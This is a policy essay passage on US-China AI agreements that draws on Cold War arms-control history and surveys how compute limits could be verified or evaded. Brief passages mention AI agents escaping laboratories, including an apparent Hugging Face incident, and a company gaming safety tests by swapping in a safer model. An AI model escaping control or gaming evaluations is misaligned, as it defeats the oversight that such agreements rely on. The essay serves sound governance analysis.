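Cold War scientists warned both superpowers about several dangers that could cross borders. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Scientists warned that continued testing would cause cancers and genetic damage far from the test sites. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against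 nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That year Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually kill about 10,000 people.

Each government suspected the other of exploiting these fears. Soviet leaders let Sakharov publish because his figures supported their call for a halt to testing. American officials noticed that Moscow announced a halt in March 1958 just after finishing a large series of tests. The two countries and Britain stopped testing that autumn, following a conference of experts on detecting tests, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon did the same. In August 1963 the three agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

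Neither government had to trust the other about fallout, because each could measure the radioactive strontium in its own country's milk and children's teeth. But the warnings were only one cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both leaders, and leaving underground tests legal avoided a long argument over inspections. The treaty addressed fallout but did not limit the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

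Nuclear tests left strontium in milk, which rival governments could each measure for themselves, but AI has no equivalent. An agent that escapes from an American laboratory may leave no trace in China, and there is nothing yet to detect from a superintelligence that has not been built. If agents escaped in both countries, however, each government would have its own evidence.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four other American scientists published a study of nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from burning cities and dust from explosions could block sunlight and cool the surface to about −17°C within a month. Even a country that won a nuclear war might then starve. This is the Cold War warning most similar to the claim that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, because the scientists predicted that the attacker would suffer too, and they relied on models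 of something that had never happened.

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) examined how Moscow was using the idea of nuclear winter. It found that Soviet research relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. Soviet scientists publicly insisted that the effects were certain and severe, but privately admitted substantial uncertainty. The report concluded that Moscow was mainly running a propaganda campaign to convince Western publics that the American arsenal was already too large.

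The CIA expected no change in Soviet weapons policy, because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders saw no sign that the theory had affected American weapons programmes. Because the theory conflicted with Soviet plans for fighting a war, the analysts also expected Soviet officials to demand a standard of proof so high that probably nobody could meet it. A government that is counting on AI to win might treat warnings about loss of control in the same way.

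The analysts suggested watching for whether the Soviet Union stored enough food for about a year, an expensive step its leaders might take if they began to take nuclear winter seriously. The United States would have struggled to pass the same test. A spokesman for its civil defence agency admitted that it had not examined the long-range implications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Yet an internal American study had projected that land areas could cool by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text on Portside. American officials therefore had their own reasons for concern while dismissing the Soviet campaign.

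Historians disagree about whether nuclear winter made any difference. Many have dismissed it as a political movement, and by 1986 other American modellers expected much milder cooling. A more favourable account holds that it influenced the American debate despite the disputed science and also found an audience in the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power three months after the CIA assessment, said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, when he also had a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster to think about. The warning probably gave him another argument for cuts he already wanted. The CIA may have been right about the leaders of 1984 but underestimated how much the same evidence could influence a new one.

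### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered its stocks destroyed. Scientists including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had warned that such weapons were unpredictable and added little to the strength of a country with nuclear bombs. American research could also teach poorer countries how to kill on a large scale at low cost. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

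Ken Alibek, a senior official in the secret Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. The United States may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued that an American double-agent operation had fed Moscow false reports of continuing secret work. Ambition also contributed to the Soviet programme. Leading Soviet biologists had told the government that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and military money helped them rebuild a field that Stalin had wrecked.

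Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons was sincere, but it gave the Soviet Union only weak evidence of that. The United States had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little, and Soviet inspectors had no right to check whether the laboratories had stopped. The United States would sacrifice far more by giving up frontier AI, and China would find that more convincing, but only if it could see that the work had ended.

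The case also shows that goodwill among scientists is not enough. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. Meselson, who had helped to end the US biological weapons programme, thought this explanation plausible for years. In the 1990s he led an investigation that traced the deaths to the military site.

### Whether AI experts can form an epistemic community

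Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share a view of what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and what governments should do. Members who work for rival countries can still recognise the same danger in the same evidence.

Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in 1992. In his account, the community began in the United States, where strategists and scientists, many at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out around 1960 why enemies might limit weapons without becoming friends. If each side could retaliate after any attack, neither would gain by striking first. Missile defences could upset this balance, because a protected country might be tempted to attack. Some members of the group joined the Kennedy administration and turned the theory into policy, and others explained it to Soviet scientists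 at private meetings.

Soviet leaders took time to accept the theory. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument and said that defence was moral. Five years later his government signed a treaty that limited missile defences to two sites in each country. Adler thinks the spread of American ideas helped make this possible. Soviet leaders may also have signed because they feared the United States would build better defences than theirs. But without a shared theory, negotiators would have struggled to see why a defensive weapon belonged in an arms control treaty.

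Edelman describes something similar on a smaller scale in AI. Experts kept talking unofficially through several administrations when formal contact had stopped, and helped correct each side's fears about AI in the other's nuclear command. These talks gave officials a basis for the 2024 statement. Sullivan, who helped negotiate the statement, values unofficial talks but says they cannot replace talks between governments.

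The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety partly fit Adler's description, since they include respected people from both countries and have agreed on red lines. Americans also have some access to Chinese officials. In April 2026, Kelly and colleagues met officials, researchers and company representatives in Shanghai and Beijing, and made their case with arguments from both Confucian and Western philosophy. But they were two former American officials and a former RAND researcher, so some listeners may have wondered whose interests they served.

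The AI scientists have not agreed on how control would fail or at what point. Adler's strategists could explain which weapons made war more likely and write treaty terms to match. AI researchers disagree about whether today's methods could produce an uncontrollable system, and those who want to slow down have not agreed on what should trigger a slowdown. The dialogues have so far produced a shared concern and some shared vocabulary, but not a theory that two governments could use to decide what to limit.

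American and Chinese laboratories could run joint experiments on properly isolated computers. Each could give its own agents the kind of impossible task that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the laboratories could then compare what the agents did. If Chinese agents also tried to break out, officials in Beijing would have evidence from their own scientists.

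## Whether an agreement could be verified

Even if rival governments believed each other's warnings, each would want proof that the other was keeping its promises. In September 2026, top American officials doubted that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement on AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. That doubt is too sweeping for an agreement limiting the number of chips in known data centres, which inspectors could count today. It is reasonable for an agreement limiting what those chips compute, because nobody can yet reliably confirm that without seeing the owner's secrets. It is also reasonable for an agreement limiting research on algorithms, because no known method would reliably find a few researchers working on a small cluster.

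### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement on loss of control might cap large training runs, restrict laboratories' use of AI to build better AI, or require safety tests before release. These activities leave very different evidence for a verifier to check.

A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that AI development needs and concludes that chips are the easiest to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. But a satellite photograph of a data centre, or even a count of its chips, doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

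AI research by AI systems is harder to detect because it can use the same chips, in the same buildings, as a company's commercial service. From outside, an agent that designs training experiments looks much like one that writes software for a customer. Inspectors who only tested a company's public products would miss this research.

A safety test may take only a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the model, so it leaves almost no physical trace. An inspector can ask for the results but also needs to know that the company ran the test on the model it actually uses. Baker and colleagues describe how a company could cheat by writing code that swaps in a safer model whenever a safety question arrives.

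### Four ways to cheat

Baker and colleagues, three of them at RAND, interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, which had not been through formal peer review. In their scheme, each side confidentially declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. A cheat then has four options:

- give a false account of what a declared cluster did;
- declare truthfully something that breaks the rules, and hope nobody notices;
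- run undeclared work on a declared cluster;
- hide a whole cluster.

An inspection system is only about as good as its defence against the easiest method of evasion, because a sensible cheat will choose that method.

The scheme covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 such chips running for two months would do roughly ten times as much computing as the MIRI draft treaty allows for training a model. So even if the scheme worked as well as Baker and colleagues hope, it could miss serious violations of that treaty.

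One proposal has six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle guard against all four kinds of cheating the proposal considers, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip could keep a record of its own work. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with unapproved basic software. The approved software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A secure count of the certificates would show whether the owner had deleted any. Chips could also be made to slow down unless their permission to run was regularly renewed, so that hidden clusters would be useless.

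On-chip verification would monitor a chip's work more directly than any other layer, but the owner could defeat it by breaking the chip's security. Baker and colleagues think current security features are probably too weak to stop a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Each government would also have to trust chips that its rival's companies might have designed or made. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

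### Devices attached to the chips

Inspectors could instead leave the AI chips alone and attach separate devices that both sides had examined. Some of these devices would be network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts would then check whether the sample fits the work the owner declared.

The best place for a tap is between individual chips, but the connections there are proprietary and carry about a terabyte per second. Companies would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to add taps there. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would capture less of the traffic. An owner could also encrypt the traffic or send data by a hidden route. Even with a good sample of the traffic, nobody has found a way to prove that a cluster ran only the declared program.

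Another layer of verification would combine sensors, such as electricity meters, with partial repetition of declared training runs. Inspectors would pick random segments of a run and repeat them on computers that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be true, although a clever owner might fake records that pass the test. The sensors would show how heavily all the chips had been used, so inspectors could look for computing that the declared jobs did not explain.

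Inspectors would struggle to check a company's declared work against its chip-hours because chips vary greatly in how efficiently they work. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Inspectors assume that its software uses 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, so the declared work appears to account for every hour. If the company secretly achieves 50 per cent, that work takes only 8 million chip-hours. The other 2 million would be enough for about seven training runs at the MIRI draft's upper limit. If inspectors assumed 50 per cent instead, an honest company that achieved only 40 would seem to be hiding chip-hours.

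### People who know

The other three layers rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Builders, chip suppliers and maintenance staff might also know about a hidden data centre.

A hotline would not be enough for whistleblowers in an authoritarian state. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send all relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who reported something. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds rewards and asylum for whistleblowers' families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and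 has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A government could evade all three layers by using a small, loyal and closely watched team. Even large programmes can stay hidden. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know, because a laboratory that automates its research needs fewer researchers. Still, these three layers are the closest of the six to being ready for use, because they need no new technology.

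### How much work remains

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on several open problems. These include checking that a finished chip matches its published design and detecting code written to fool a repeated run. They give no timetable, but they propose building and testing prototypes, then having the best available hackers attack them, and then manufacturing them. Precise monitoring could require a device for every AI chip, in which case factories would have to make millions. In 2024, research grants for one family of such devices totaled $4.1 million.

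In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart likewise judged that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. They thought a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. They were more hopeful about acting before the technology is ready, because physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections "currently deployable", but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously.

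Scher and Thiergart's optimism depends on governments badly wanting an agreement to work. It also depends on tracking chips, because a party that cheated could spread one training run over many sites. They warn that it might combine groups of about 5,000 chips this way, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres as well as giant ones.

Work published in 2026 had begun to turn some of these ideas into designs and measurements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it trained models, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. The trial usefully included an attempt to cheat, in which researchers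 hid some training inside a declared service for users. But testing one chip in a laboratory is much simpler than inspecting a data centre whose owner has thousands of chips and a government's help in deceiving inspectors.

### What inspectors might learn

Inspections that can detect cheating may still be politically unacceptable, because inspectors may see more than they need to. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Inspections must reveal enough for one side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the inspected side becomes easier to defeat. States will not reach a deal if no level of inspection meets both conditions.

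Their model also shows how good detection has to be. One state can try to arm secretly in each period, at a cost *k*, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state notices it with probability τ. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, which the watching state can use to reward compliance, and *G* is what the cheat gains by arming successfully. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, a deal without inspections is possible if

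[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected profit from one attempt. As an invented example, let λ be 10 per cent, *S* 20 and *k* 1. If successful cheating is worth 60, the deal can hold as long as the other state notices at least 17 per cent of failed attempts. If it is worth 200, the other state must notice about 94 per cent.

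Spies and satellites might be enough to verify an agreement about a weapon that gives a modest advantage. A government that thinks superintelligence would let it dominate the world has much more to gain by cheating, so its rival would want inspections. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence would expect to gain less, so weaker checks could be enough. In the earlier invented race with risks of 30 and 40 per cent, for instance, each state needed to be only two-thirds confident that the other would hold back.

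Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between openness and security in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made other countries think it was still hiding weapons, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

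The conflict may be sharper for AI than it was for most weapons, because copying a model's parameters gives an inspector the model itself, while missiles can be counted without being handed over. Training code and methods are nearly as valuable. A list of data centres would be less useful to a competitor, though it could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that danger.

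### Confirming a fact without revealing a model

Some methods could let inspectors check a model without seeing how it works. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips, lets two parties put encrypted information into a program that both have approved. The company supplies its model, the inspectors supply their test, and only the result comes out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial shows that cooperative partners can use the method, but a government might be able to break into the chips.

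A trusted cluster protects the same secrets with guards and walls. The inspectors provide the computers and make sure nobody tampers with them. The inspected country controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. It can limit the output to a "yes" or "no". Unlike Confidential Computing, this doesn't require inspectors to trust the company's chips, but somebody has to build the clusters and write tests that are hard to fool.

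Inspectors could check compliance with some rules without seeing any code or models. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little data, but they could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would only need to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them.

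A test that reveals little is less helpful when its result is unclear. If a trusted cluster reports that a training record doesn't quite match, the cause might be cheating or a harmless rounding error. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation first, then investigate that site more closely, and perhaps demand to see code. In an emergency, inspectors could ask for the chips to be switched off. A company that agreed only to yes-or-no answers could therefore end up revealing more after a false alarm, and its government would want strict rules on when that could happen.

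### The Geneva experts of 1958

Soviet and Western scientists agreed on how to verify a nuclear test ban before their governments had negotiated one. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. They recommended a network of about 170 stations on land and ten ships, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They concluded that the network could identify most explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

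The experts had based their conclusions about underground tests largely on one small American explosion the year before. That October the United States set off several more. The new data suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and in January 1959 American officials announced that the same network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Soviet negotiators, who thought they had a settled scientific basis for a ban, suspected the Americans of looking for a way out and at first refused to discuss the figures. Later that year the RAND physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could weaken the tremor from a bomb, perhaps by a factor of as much as 300, by exploding it in a huge underground cavity.

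The United States and the Soviet Union then argued over inspections, which the Soviet Union saw as a cover for spying. By early 1963 it would accept two or three a year on its territory, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that August banned only the nuclear tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders, so both moved their testing underground.

The scientists' agreement was useful because it gave the diplomats a common plan to argue about. But the scientists had put a number on their system before anyone had tried hard to defeat it. Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they relied on a laboratory result, such as the H200 measurements, before hostile experts had attacked the method. Baker and colleagues' proposal to bring in the best hackers before mass production would reduce that risk.

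The 1963 treaty also shows that when governments ban only what they can detect, the work can move to forms they can't. If they capped only large training runs, laboratories would have more reason to look for progress in small experiments. Such a cap might still be worth having, as the treaty did stop most of the fallout. The dispute also led the United States to spend heavily on earthquake research, and detection improved over decades. In 2006, the monitoring network built for the full test ban treaty of 1996 picked up North Korea's first nuclear test, which was probably smaller than a kiloton.

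### The hardest cases

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem, since they would force inspectors to watch ever smaller computing clusters. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back a given capability forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build them.

Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, shows how difficult its ban on research would be to check. According to an analysis he cites, researchers developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to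 find. He also expects that criminalising the research would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

Consumer hardware also makes verification harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that about 100 high-end gaming chips can match 33 H100s, and people would object to inspections of their homes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors.

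Limits on AI research by AI systems would be somewhat easier to check in a known laboratory. Scher's 28 possible methods include resident inspectors, like those who have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI tools that scan a company's code for forbidden experiments. These tools would have to be hard to trick. Outside known laboratories, AI systems doing research are harder to find than human researchers because anyone who has a model can copy it. But inspectors can monitor AI systems far more closely than they can monitor people, without violating anyone's privacy.

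A hidden data centre might be underground, under water or inside an ordinary-looking factory. Satellites can help find one, but Baker and colleagues and the MIRI report prefer to track chips from the few factories that make the most advanced ones. Random checks can work well for detecting large diversions. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 5,000. Inspectors who check 1,000 chips at random have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If the country has moved only 16 chips, the chance is under 2 per cent. The checks would also miss chips that were never on the register, including smuggled ones and any that a country made in secret.

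*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check some chips' locations by timing their replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. But if someone extracted the chip's secret key, a different machine could reply in its place. The paper suggests developing such methods for American export controls first and using them for international agreements later. That would test the methods in practice, but Chinese officials might then see them as tools of containment.

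Inspectors would need the right to enter suspected undeclared sites quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. Its existence may deter some cheating, but it doesn't show whether China or the United States would open a secret site to the other.

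Military programmes combine most of these difficulties. If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could move forbidden work into them. If it included them, inspectors would ask to enter some of the most secret buildings in the country. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states may want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. The same chips can serve both. Trusted clusters might one day reassure military leaders that inspectors would learn only whether a training run was too large, but neither country has shown any sign of accepting such an arrangement.

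Promises about human control of weapons are even harder to check. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike could not tell whether the officer had used their own judgment or just followed a machine's advice, and the army could change the software the next day. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons therefore depends on each government wanting to keep it.

A promise not to publish a dangerous model's parameters is easy to check, because anyone can see when they are published. Once a company has published them, making the model "open-weight", inspectors cannot know who has copies or what those people do with them. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring a powerful model by keeping its parameters inside a closely watched data centre, which is impossible if anyone can download them.

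### Which promises could be checked

The ratings in the table are for agreements under which both governments would let inspectors into declared sites where necessary. They are based on the evidence about each method and on how a government could break the promise.

| Promise | Could the other side check it? | Method or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish the parameters of certain models | Now | A public release is visible to everyone |
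| To limit the number of chips at declared sites | Now | Inspectors, cameras and chip records |
| To switch off declared clusters for a time | Now | Inspectors and electricity meters |
| To warn of serious incidents | Only partly | The other side may never learn of an incident that a government hides |
| To run agreed safety tests | Now with open access; in years without it | Proving that the tested model is the one in use |
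| To keep large training runs below a limit | After years of work | Taps, sensors and repeated runs are not ready |
| To restrict AI research by AI in known laboratories | After years of work, and perhaps only partly | It looks like other use of the same models |
| To stop small-scale research on algorithms | No known reliable method | A few chips are enough for many experiments |
| To control the use of models already published | No known method | Nobody knows where all the copies are |
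| To keep humans in charge of military decisions | No known method | Secret systems, and approval that may be a formality |

The promises that inspectors could check now are mostly broad restrictions. A meter can show that a cluster is off much more easily than a sensor can show that it is running only permitted work. A short shutdown of the largest declared clusters would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that stopped only dangerous training. It would also be far more disruptive, because medical research and ordinary business use might stop too.

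American officials are therefore right that nobody could fully verify a lasting ban on superintelligence with known methods. They have less reason to dismiss a temporary limit on the largest projects, since a rival that broke it would have to hide thousands of chips and the people who run them. Inspectors might well discover this, but the two governments would still have to decide how to respond. Verifying a limit that left ordinary AI services running would require better tools, and Scher and Thiergart warn that work on several of them has to begin long before they are needed for a treaty.
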